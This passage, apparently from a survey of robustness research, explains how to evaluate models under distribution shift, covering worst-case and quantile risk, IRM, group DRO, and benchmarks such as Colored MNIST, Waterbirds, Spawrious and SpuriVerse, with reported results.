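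The worst case does not depend on $p$, but it can be measured only if the set includes a bad hospital. If 10% of hospitals are bad, a random sample of ten will contain none of them 35% of the time. The developer would then record 90% as both A's average and its worst score. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, point out that held-out domains give an unbiased estimate of the expected error but typically not of the worst-case error. Adding a hospital can raise or lower the average error, but it cannot lower the maximum.

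A low average error can hide bad domains even when they are common. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, compare a model with 30% error in every domain to one with no errors in half the domains and 50% error in the other half. ERM on the pooled data would choose the second model, because its average error is 25%. A model that is perfect in three quarters of the domains and wrong about every example in the rest would also have an average error of 25%.

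The spread of errors across domains gives some of the missing information. If a model's error has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the population of domains, then Li and colleagues show that a randomly drawn domain satisfies

$$R_d(f) \le \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}}$$

with probability at least $1-\kappa$. If the ten hospitals were the whole population, A's error would have a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 15 points. The bound for $\kappa = 10\%$ is 60%, which is exactly A's error at the tenth hospital. B's standard deviation is zero, so its bound is 16% for every $\kappa$. The bound is only as good as the estimate of $\sigma$, though, and a sample that misses the tenth hospital would put A's at zero as well.

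Li and colleagues use related bounds to argue that a tuning strategy that works for the average should also work for the worst case, because the same model complexity minimizes both bounds. Their argument applies to tuning a training method, but not to choosing between finished models, as A and B show.

A developer who can recognize the bad kind of hospital in advance can do better than either model alone. Using A at the nine hospitals and B at the tenth gives an average of 89.4% and a worst case of 84%.

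### Good performance with a chosen probability

Many users want something between the average and the maximum. They can tolerate a few bad sites, but not many. In quantile risk minimization, the method that Eastwood and colleagues propose, the user chooses a probability $\alpha$, and the method looks for the model with the lowest error $t$ such that

$$\Pr_{d\sim Q}\left(R_d(f)\le t\right)\ge\alpha.$$

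With $\alpha = 1$, the $\alpha$-quantile of a model's error across domains is its worst-case error, excluding domains of probability zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is the median, which equals the average when the model's errors are symmetric around it. In the hospital example, a user who chooses $\alpha = 0.9$ prefers model A, because its error is at most 10% at nine of the ten hospitals and B's is 16%. With $\alpha = 0.95$, A's figure is 60%, so the user prefers B.

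The training algorithm measures the model's error in each training domain, places a small bell curve over each error, and adds the curves to get a smooth distribution. It then adjusts the model to lower the $\alpha$-quantile of that distribution. Without the smoothing, the estimate would rule out any future domain being worse than the worst one in training. How far the smoothed distribution extends past that worst error depends on the width of the curves, which is an assumption about unseen domains.

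As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the algorithm favours models whose error is the same in every domain. Eastwood and colleagues tried this on Colored MNIST, where colour agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains but 10% in the test domain. Quantile training reached 71.4% accuracy, against 27.9% for ERM and 72.1% for a model given only grey digits. The 71.4% result required an initial period of ERM training, without which accuracy was 53.4%.

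They also used iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset from WILDS, with 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The figures below are losses, so lower is better.

| Training method | Average over test cameras | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

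Training for the 90% quantile gave the best result at that quantile, and training for the 99% quantile gave the best result at the worst camera. Here the tail improved without making the average worse. On a second WILDS dataset, of molecules, ERM had a lower average loss than training with $\alpha = 0.99$ (0.051 against 0.053), the lowest of any method, but a higher loss in the worst domain (16.04 against 7.16). The molecule result is weaker evidence about the tail because the domains contain 3.6 examples on average, so one or two molecules can decide which domain is worst.

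Estimating a quantile takes many test domains. Five popular datasets have only four or six domains each, too few for a meaningful comparison of tails, so Eastwood and colleagues do not make one. For example, suppose a tester picks hospitals at random and a finished model passes at all of them. The tester needs 29 hospitals to be 95% confident that the model would fail at fewer than 10% of the population of hospitals, and 299 to be equally confident that it would fail at fewer than 1%.

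The probability $\alpha$ holds for future domains only if they and the training domains are drawn independently from the same population. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this is rarely true, since hospitals, for example, share funders and service providers. They suggest getting closer to it by picking 100 US hospitals at random, labeling data from them, training the model and then using it in all US hospitals. The guarantee would still not cover hospitals that open later.

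### The worst case within plausible limits

A user who cannot sample many sites may still know what could change between them. For example, a hospital might order fewer blood tests while treating the same kinds of patients. The user can then look for the worst case among such changes, using data from a single source.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, have the user name three things: the variables $Z$ whose distribution must stay fixed, the variables $W$ that may change, and a share $s$ of the population. Their method finds the subpopulation of size $s$ with the highest average loss, subject to $Z$ having the same distribution in it as in the full data. If $\mu(W,Z)$ is the expected loss for given values of the variables, the worst-case loss is

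$$\max_{h}\ \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[h(W,Z)\mid Z\right]=s,$$

where $h$, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of patients with those values to include.

Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 5% of patients who had a blood test and 25% of those who had none. Doctors test half the patients at every age, so the average error is 15%. If the age distribution is held fixed and $s = 60\%$, the worst subpopulation contains all the untested patients and a fifth of the tested ones. Its error is 21.7%, which is the error to expect at a hospital that tests one patient in six. Without the constraint on age, the method might instead pick out the age groups that are hardest to diagnose. In a real diagnostic task, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution from the full data when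 all the features could vary, but nearly the same one when only the test orders could.

Choosing $s$ is difficult. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) simulates a hospital that tests 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. For any $s$ below 27%, the worst subpopulation contains only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. No hospital tests patients this way, but a user could choose $s = 20\%$ without noticing that it implies this.

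Their alternative is to limit the change itself. The user expresses the chance of a test as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a test divided by the chance of no test. The log-odds can shift by $\delta_0$ for healthy patients and $\delta_1$ for sick ones, and the user searches within a bound for the pair of shifts that harms performance most. If each shift is at most 1 in either direction, the testing rate can range from 12% to 50% for healthy patients and from 50% to 88% for sick ones. A clinician can judge whether those ranges are realistic.

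To find the worst change, Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the training distribution by a quadratic function,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx \mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $g$ is the rate at which the average loss changes as $\delta$ moves away from zero, and $H$ describes how that rate itself changes. They estimate both from the original data, and a standard algorithm then finds the maximum within the bound. The approximation gets worse as the shifts get larger.

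One test of the method used a classifier that assigns a gender to computer-generated faces, with 31 adjustable quantities such as how often older women are bald. With the length of the vector of changes limited to 2, the worst shift lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, and 400 random shifts of the same size all did less harm. With a limit of 8, accuracy fell by an average of 23 points. A worst-case score of this kind is therefore hard to interpret without its limit. The search is also useful as an audit, because it identifies the change that lowers accuracy most. In one typical run, that change made baldness more common in older women and lipstick less common in young women, which suggests that the classifier relied on both.

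A user can also limit which mechanisms may change without limiting how much they change. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) start from a causal diagram that shows which variables influence which and marks the mechanisms that may differ between domains. They then compute the largest error in the new domain under any causal model that fits both the diagram and the source data.

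One of their examples shows why such knowledge is useful. A classifier that uses an unstable feature $W$ has at most 4% error in each of two source domains and 49% in the target. A classifier that uses only the direct causes of the label has 20% error everywhere. A third classifier uses a feature $Z$ that copies the label 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise, and its error is between 3% and 5% in all three domains. As long as the way $Z$ arises stays the same, this classifier's error cannot exceed 10%, however much $W$ changes. A user without the diagram might reject $Z$ because it depends partly on $W$, and settle for the classifier with 20% error.

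All these methods can give false confidence if the real change lies outside the limits, as Thams and colleagues warn. They also cannot test situations missing from the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency-department records cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department.

### Guarantees when domains come at random

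What can a developer promise about domains that nobody has tested? If they are random draws from the same population as the training domains, quite a lot. Dwork and colleagues assume that some model in the class under consideration has an error comfortably below a threshold $\tau$, say 30%, in every domain. They make no other assumption about how the domains are related. The learner picks the model whose largest error over the $n$ training domains is smallest, a goal similar to that of group DRO, which trains for the worst group. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains where this model's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order of

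$$\frac{G\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The number $G$, called the domain shattering dimension, measures how freely models in a class can do well in some domains and badly in others. It is the largest number of domains for which the class contains a model for every combination of successes and failures. If every model that is good at one hospital is about as good at all the others, $G$ is at most 1. If the class contains a model for every combination of successes and failures at ten hospitals, $G$ is at least 10, and the developer needs many more hospitals to rule out the models that fail elsewhere.

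Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of hospitals halves the bound on the share that fail. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general, though the proof adds a few artificial domains to the family and uses a slightly stricter threshold. The guarantee covers most new domains, but not all. $G$ is also generally hard to compute, so the formula does not give a hospital network the number of sites it needs.

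### Guarantees when an adversary chooses the domains

The next hospital may not come from the same population as the training hospitals. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) considers a developer who trains a model at well-funded research hospitals for use in rural ones. If an adversary chooses both the training domains and the new domain, no method can guarantee a low error. For example, if all the training hospitals are identical and the new one is very different, the training data contain no information about the difference.

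They prove a relative guarantee instead. Each training hospital eliminates every model whose error there exceeds a limit $\beta$. Let $S$ be the set of models that survive at all $k$ hospitals. For every possible new domain $d$, the learned model $\hat f$ satisfies

$$R_d(\hat f)\le \max_{f\in S} R_d(f)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance. The learned model is about as good as the worst survivor, or better. That seems like a feeble promise, but the training data give no reason to prefer one survivor to another.

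In the ten-hospital example, the guarantee for a hospital like the tenth depends more on whether the training sites include the tenth than on how many ordinary hospitals they include. Suppose A and B are the only candidates and $\beta$ is 20%. If the tenth hospital is among the training sites, it rules out A, and the guarantee for any similar hospital is B's error of 16%. If the training sites are only the other nine, both models remain candidates, and the guarantee for a hospital like the tenth is 60%, even if the developer picks B.

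The developer can relax the rule and keep models that fail at a fraction $\gamma$ of the training hospitals, for instance because a few sites have unreliable records. This makes the guarantee weaker, since there are more survivors, but it takes much less data. If $a$ is the largest error that the best all-round model makes at any training hospital and $v$ measures the complexity of the model class, the number of labelled examples for the strict rule grows in the hardest cases as

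$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-a)^2}\;k\left(v+\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Under the relaxed rule, $1/\gamma$ replaces $k$. With 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma = 1\%$, the relaxed rule needs roughly a tenth as many examples. The ten-hospital example shows what the developer gives up. With $\gamma = 10\%$, model A survives despite its failure at the tenth hospital.

The relaxed rule also helps when hospitals are drawn at random. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu show that any model that passes it will do well at most new hospitals from the same population, though the share where it fails can be up to $\gamma$ larger. With this rule, the total number of labelled patients no longer has to grow with the number of hospitals, though the number of hospitals must still grow with the domain shattering dimension.

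In the hardest cases, labelled patients from the new hospital do not reduce the amount of training data needed until there are enough of them to train a model from scratch. This result is about learning a model from a large class of models, and checking two finished models is far easier. For example, out of 30 labelled patients at the tenth hospital, model A would get about 12 right and model B about 25.

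### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Eastwood and colleagues object that training for the worst domain tends to produce overly cautious models, because worst-case outcomes are unlikely in practice. Model B, for example, gives up six points at nine hospitals to perform better at the tenth. Thams and colleagues make a similar point about a diagnostic model that ignores blood tests because testing policies might change. If policies can change only a little, that model throws away useful information.

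The usual reply is that nobody knows the population of future domains, so nobody knows that the bad ones are unlikely. For example, hospitals buy new scanners, and companies sell models to countries where they collected no data. Even WILDS may not offer a random sample of domains. Eastwood and colleagues suspect that its test cameras are not a random sample, because its test domains tend to be harder than its training domains.

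This reply is right about forecasts that go beyond the sampled population, but it does not justify preparing for every conceivable domain. If the set of domains has no limits, every model will fail on some domain, and the worst-case score cannot help anyone choose between models. A user who rejects the average because they don't know how often each domain will occur still needs to know which domains can occur.

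Users can often decide without knowing the exact frequencies. In the hospital example, B scores six points lower at each ordinary hospital and 44 points higher at each bad one, so the user needs to judge only whether more than 12% of future hospitals will be bad. A hospital network that has tested hundreds of its own hospitals at random can probably judge this, but a company about to enter a new country probably can't. B is the safer choice for the company because, if it turns out to be the wrong one, the average score will be at most six points lower.

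The objection about pessimism applies less to audits such as the background swap, which do not estimate how often a failure will occur. If an audit traced model A's failure at the tenth hospital to a mark that the hospital's scanner prints on images, the developer could crop out the mark and retrain the model, and might no longer have to choose between the two models.

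## Controlled experiments: benchmarks built to break a correlation

Real training and test sets rarely differ only in how one cue correlates with the label, so researchers construct datasets that do, for instance by colouring digits or pasting birds onto new backgrounds. They can then attribute a drop in accuracy to that cue. But because they also choose how strong the correlation is in training and how much it changes in the test set, the result doesn't show how often such a shift would occur at a real site.

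### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, is a set of red and green handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 get the label 1, and then a random quarter of the labels are flipped. The shape of the digit therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain, and no model that ignores colour can expect to exceed that accuracy on new data. Red is matched with label 1 and green with label 0 in a random 90% of the images in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain, and the remaining images get the opposite colour.

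The benchmark depends on flipping a quarter of the labels, which makes colour a better cue than shape in training, as the background was in the two-cue example of cows and camels. Without the flips, shape would predict the label perfectly, and the most accurate model for the training data would not need colour.

| | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
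| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

A model that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. ERM scored slightly above 85% in training, probably because the network memorized some images. It scored 17.1% in the test, so it seems to have made slight use of shape. The control, a model given grey digits, lost only half a point between training and test, so colour accounts for practically all of ERM's 70-point fall.

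### How invariant risk minimization works

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) exploits the disagreement between the two training domains. A red image has the label 1 about 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other, so no single level of confidence in colour suits both. Shape deserves 75% confidence in both. IRM therefore looks for a representation $\Phi$, meaning the features that the network computes from the image, for which the same final classifier $w$ is optimal in every training domain $e$:

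$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

This is hard to solve because each condition contains an optimization problem of its own. The practical version replaces the conditions with a penalty. It multiplies the network's output by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and checks whether changing $w$ would lower the loss in any domain:

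$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

A model that uses only colour and gives its answers 85% confidence, the right level for the pooled data, has an output of 1.73 in log-odds. The loss would be lowest with $w$ at 1.27 in the 90% domain and at 0.80 in the 80% domain. The slopes of the loss at $w=1$ are −0.087 and +0.087. They cancel in the average, so ERM would not rescale the output. The penalty squares the slopes before adding them, so they no longer cancel. For a model that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, both slopes are zero.

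The penalty cannot detect a cue that is equally reliable in every training domain. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training domains, IRM would not discourage a model from using it. Pooling and shuffling data from several sources, a common practice, destroys the information that IRM needs. MNIST is an example, because the digits came from different writers under different conditions, and its creators mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike.

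Too large a weight $\lambda$ can produce a model that is stable but useless, because a model that gives every image the same neutral output has a penalty of zero.

### Later results on Colored MNIST

The 66.9% proved hard to reproduce in other settings. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports 10.0% in the reversed domain for both IRM and ERM when models were selected using only data from the training domains. Colour predicts the label in those data, so this usual selection method favours a model that relies on colour. When models were selected using held-out data from the reversed domain, IRM scored 51.0% and ERM 26.5%. Developers cannot select models this way if they do not yet know what the shift will be.

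*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a similarly disappointing result on another set of coloured digits, where IRM, run with its inventors' code, did no better than ERM, while a model trained on grey digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* includes variants in which colour is the stable cue and the digit is the changing one, and the failures of the practical version of IRM were more evident on these variants.

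The choice of training domains matters as much as the method. The TCRI experiments added a third training domain to the usual two and tested on the reversed domain, again using data from that domain to select models. They included group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which trains to reduce the loss of the group where it is highest. Here, each training domain was a group.

| How often colour agreed with the label in training | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
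|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 26.0% |
| 90%, 80% and 70% | 16.3% | 43.8% | 36.4% |
| 90%, 80% and 20% | 52.6% | 51.7% | 71.4% |

Adding a third domain with 70% agreement did not help ERM, because colour was still the better cue on average. With a 20% domain instead, colour agrees with the label only 63% of the time overall if the three domains are equally large, so the most accurate model for the training data follows shape. By the definition in the theory section, this domain turns a well-specified split into a misspecified one. Group DRO came close to the 75% ceiling. ERM reached only 52.6%, so the network still relied partly on colour, even though following shape would have been more accurate on the pooled data.

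IRM's scores of about 51% are far above the 10% of a model that follows colour, but close to the 50% that guessing gives on a task with two classes. The same work proposes a method called TCRI. Without any data from the reversed domain for model selection, its better version scored 53.0% there and 54.7% and 60.1% in the other two domains, where shape alone would give 75%. Its accuracy was similar across domains partly because it was low in all of them.

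A tester can also reverse a correlation by regrouping existing pictures, without altering any. The TCRI experiments did this with PACS, a dataset of photographs, cartoons and paintings. The task was to tell urban subjects, such as houses and guitars, from non-urban ones, such as elephants. In one domain the urban pictures were cartoons and the non-urban ones were paintings, and in another the styles were swapped. ERM scored 31.2% and 42.8% on these two domains, both worse than guessing, and 97.6% on photographs.

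### Waterbirds

Colored MNIST is easy to analyse, but coloured digits look little like photographs. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more realistic test, Waterbirds, which combines birds from one existing image collection with backgrounds from another. It shows waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, and landbirds against either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each class appears against the matching background, and the smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images.

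In the test set, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water, so the test set as a whole removes the correlation between background and class without inverting it. The worst-group score, however, comes from a group whose background is associated with the other class. A model that recognizes 99% of birds on matching backgrounds and 60% on mismatched ones would score 79.5% on average but at most 60% on its worst group.

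| Share of birds on a matching background | Accuracy of this model |
|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 97% |
| 50%, correlation removed | 79.5% |
| 5%, correlation inverted | 62% |
| None | 60% |

The worst-group accuracy is 60%, which is what the model would score if every background were wrong. No other mixture of the four groups would give a lower score, because a weighted average cannot fall below its smallest term.

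Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the four groups by their shares of the training data, which makes it an in-distribution score rather than a plain average over the balanced test set. With standard training, ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The plain average over the test images would lie between the two, so anyone comparing average accuracy on Waterbirds across papers has to check the weights first.

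### How group DRO trains on the worst group

Group DRO minimizes the largest of the groups' average losses,

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right],$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the training data of group $g$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. On Waterbirds the groups are the four combinations of bird and background.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes a training example with loss $\ell$, multiplies its group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model with a step proportional to the group's weight. With $\eta=0.1$, an example with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight by 22% before rescaling, and one with a loss of 0.1 raises it by 1%. Groups that the model gets wrong therefore count for more in training until the model improves on them. The algorithm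 takes less than 5% more computing time than ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues found that for the method to work, they also had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by training for a single pass. Otherwise, a large network can fit every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, leaving no worst group for the algorithm to improve.

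| Training on Waterbirds | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under standard training. With the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy rose to 86.7% and ERM's fell to 37.8%.

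In the ERM columns, average accuracy was 3.5 points lower after a single pass than after standard training, while worst-group accuracy was more than 53 points lower. A developer who tracked only the average would have seen a slightly weaker model and missed that it misclassified nearly every bird in one group.

Models also generalize less well on small groups. In one group DRO model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. The extra term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

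On Waterbirds, perhaps not much of group DRO's gain over ERM comes from its worst-case objective. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method, sampling equally from the four groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, against 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. The gap between equal sampling and group DRO was much wider on MultiNLI, where a model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are a misleading sign that it does. Equal sampling scored 64.8% there, below ERM's 66.4%, and group DRO scored 77.7%.

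Group DRO also depends on someone choosing the right groups. On Waterbirds, two of the four groups contain only misleading backgrounds, so a model that relies on the background has a high loss there. In the standard Colored MNIST, colour is right at least 80% of the time in both training domains, so if the domains are used as groups, there is no group in which colour is usually misleading. *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows more generally that, under mild technical conditions, minimizing the largest error over the training domains leads to a solution that minimizing some weighted average of the domain errors could also produce. No weighting of the two Colored MNIST domains makes colour unreliable.

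The groups used in training can be somewhat inexact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with lipstick in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Training on these 64 groups gave 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, below the 86.7% with the correct groups but far above ERM's 37.8%.

### What a good Waterbirds score leaves open

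A model with 91% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds no longer depends heavily on land and water backgrounds, but it may still depend on a cue that wasn't used to define the groups. Waterbirds varies only the background, so a second shortcut that works equally well in all four groups would raise every score. Later datasets include several shortcuts on purpose. UrbanCars, for example, correlates the type of car with both the background and a nearby object.

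The 95% figure is also a design choice, not an estimate of how often gulls are photographed in forests. The benchmark makes tuning easier than it would usually be in practice, because its validation set, which developers use to choose settings, is balanced like the test set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

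These benchmarks are still used. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, where it could be compared with years of earlier results. But group DRO had already passed 90% on Waterbirds in 2019, which leaves little room for a better method to stand out.

### Spawrious

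Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious* to be a harder test with more than two classes. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, to make about 152,000 images of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. The descriptions also varied fur colour, pose and time of day. They then captioned each image with a second program and discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

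In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background. In the hard variant, bulldogs appear in the jungle in 97% of their images in one training domain and 87% in the other, and on a beach in the rest. The other three breeds follow the same pattern, with mountains, snow and desert as their main backgrounds and the same beach for the rest. In the test set, each breed appears only on another breed's main training background. Every bulldog, for example, is in the mountains, where the dachshunds were in training. A model that relied only on the background would get every test image wrong.

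The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds to pairs of places. In its hard variant, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and snow in training, while labradors and corgis appear only in mountains and desert. The two pairs swap backgrounds in the test. In training, the background narrows the breed to two of the four, so a model that relies on it will choose between the two wrong breeds in the test. The training data contain no exceptions to these links, unlike in the one-to-one version.

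| Method (ResNet18 network) | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard | Average of all six variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7% | 47.0% | 63.1% |
| IRM | 63.8% | 44.5% | 60.6% |
| Group DRO | 60.9% | 52.8% | 63.5% |
| CORAL | 72.2% | 56.5% | 70.8% |
| MMD-AAE | 72.6% | 58.3% | 71.9% |

The two best methods in the table, CORAL and MMD-AAE, are designed to make the distribution of the network's features similar across training domains. On average, IRM did worse than ERM, and group DRO did barely better than ERM. Success on Colored MNIST or Waterbirds was evidently a poor predictor of success here. With the larger ResNet50 network, no method exceeded 70% on the hardest variant.

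ERM's 47% accuracy is well above the 0% that a model relying only on the background would score, so the network does use the dogs' appearance. The score alone is not enough to determine how many of the errors are due to the background, because the breeds may also be hard to tell apart. Lynch and colleagues therefore also examined the misclassified images and found further evidence that the models relied on backgrounds.

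Three features of the design make the results harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly ERM performed and give no theoretical reason why one combination is harder than another, so a low ERM score on the hard variants is partly a result of selection. Generated images also offer less control than pasted ones. A pasted bird looks the same on any background, but an image generator may draw a different bulldog in the jungle than in the mountains. Finally, in the medium one-to-one variant, the test corgis also appear on snow, which no training image contains, so that variant tests an unfamiliar background as well as misleading ones.

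### Experiments that vary or combine several shifts

Testing whether a broken correlation is harder for models than other kinds of shift requires applying each kind to the same data. Wiles and colleagues did this with six datasets and 19 methods, training more than 85,000 models. They compared a spurious correlation with two other shifts, one where some values of an attribute were rare in training and one where they were absent. They also varied the number of training examples that broke the correlation or showed the rare values.

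The best method depended on the shift. For spurious correlations, the most consistent method was a network that learned to redraw training images with a different value of the nuisance attribute, for example a red heart as a blue one. For rare attribute values, pre-training on ImageNet was the most consistent. Both methods helped in many cases, but Wiles and colleagues found no method that was best across all datasets and shifts, and no easy way to choose one in advance.

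In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to shifts that occur together. For example, a model might train on data in which colour correlates with shape and one background is missing, then be tested on every combination of colour, shape and background. They applied the three shifts of Wiles and colleagues, separately and in combination, to five datasets with labelled attributes, which gave 33 cases per dataset. In the cases with a spurious correlation, 1% of the training examples did not follow it. Across these five datasets and three field datasets, they evaluated 26 methods and more than 100,000 models.

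Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones, but adding another shift to the spurious correlation barely lowered accuracy. The spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and it was harder than the other two together.

The design explains part of this. In dSprites, one of the datasets, the label is one of three shapes. If each shape has its own colour in training and every combination is equally common in the test, two thirds of the test images have an unfamiliar combination. If one of three colours is missing from training, only a third have an unfamiliar colour. A milder correlation, with many more than 1% exceptions, might well have done less damage than a missing colour. The ranking holds for the shift strengths that Jeon and colleagues chose, and there is no common scale for comparing the strength of different shifts.

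Their comparison of methods was discouraging for specialized training. The table shows average accuracy over all the shifts in the five controlled datasets.

| Method | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with ERM | 62.4% | 81.5% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% |

RandAugment, which only applies random changes to the training images, beat both specialized methods by a wide margin when models were trained from scratch. Pre-training helped every method in the table more than switching to any other method did.

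Jeon and colleagues also found that methods that helped against one shift tended to help against the others. This finding and the inconsistent results of Wiles and colleagues can both hold, because a method can help against every shift without being the best against any. Jeon and colleagues also emphasize averages over datasets, which hide differences that someone with a single dataset would face.

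They also tested vision-language models without training them on the datasets. LLaVA-1.5 had the highest average accuracy of these on the controlled data, 88.2%, using the best of several prompts. On dSprites alone, its accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 86.4% depending on how the question was worded. Changing the wording can therefore affect accuracy as much as the shift under study, so an experiment on such a model has to hold the prompt fixed.

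### SpuriVerse: shortcuts in large vision-language models

All but the last of the experiments so far start by putting a known correlation into the training data. Researchers cannot do this with a large commercial model that has already been trained, and its training data are too vast to search for every misleading pattern. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's mistakes instead.

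GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o itself then flagged 1,717 of these errors as ones a spurious correlation could explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one example, sunlight is clearly visible but someone is holding an umbrella, and the model answers that the weather is rainy.

For each question, Yang and colleagues tested the suspected feature by generating ten images with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with the feature. This left 124 questions, each with its original image and the ten generated images that contain the feature, for a total of 1,364 items.

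The paired images are the strongest part of the design, but ten per side is a small sample. If a model were right half the time with or without the feature, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13% of the time. With three such models and independent errors, at least one would show such a gap on about a third of the questions. Chance gaps this large are rarer when accuracy is closer to 0 or 100%, and 64% of the questions passed the test, so most of the 124 effects are probably real, though some may not be.

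| Model | Original misleading images | Generated misleading images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested did worse than guessing on the original images. They chose those images because GPT-4o had failed on them, so its score of 15.3% means little. The other models' scores are more informative because they show that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The gap between misleading and ordinary questions may not be due to the misleading feature alone, because the ordinary questions are a random sample from the source benchmarks and may be easier for other reasons.

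The models in this comparison date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are no guide to the models of late 2026. A newer model may no longer rely on these 124 shortcuts but may rely on others that GPT-4o did not. To audit it properly, a tester would have to repeat the procedure with its own errors.

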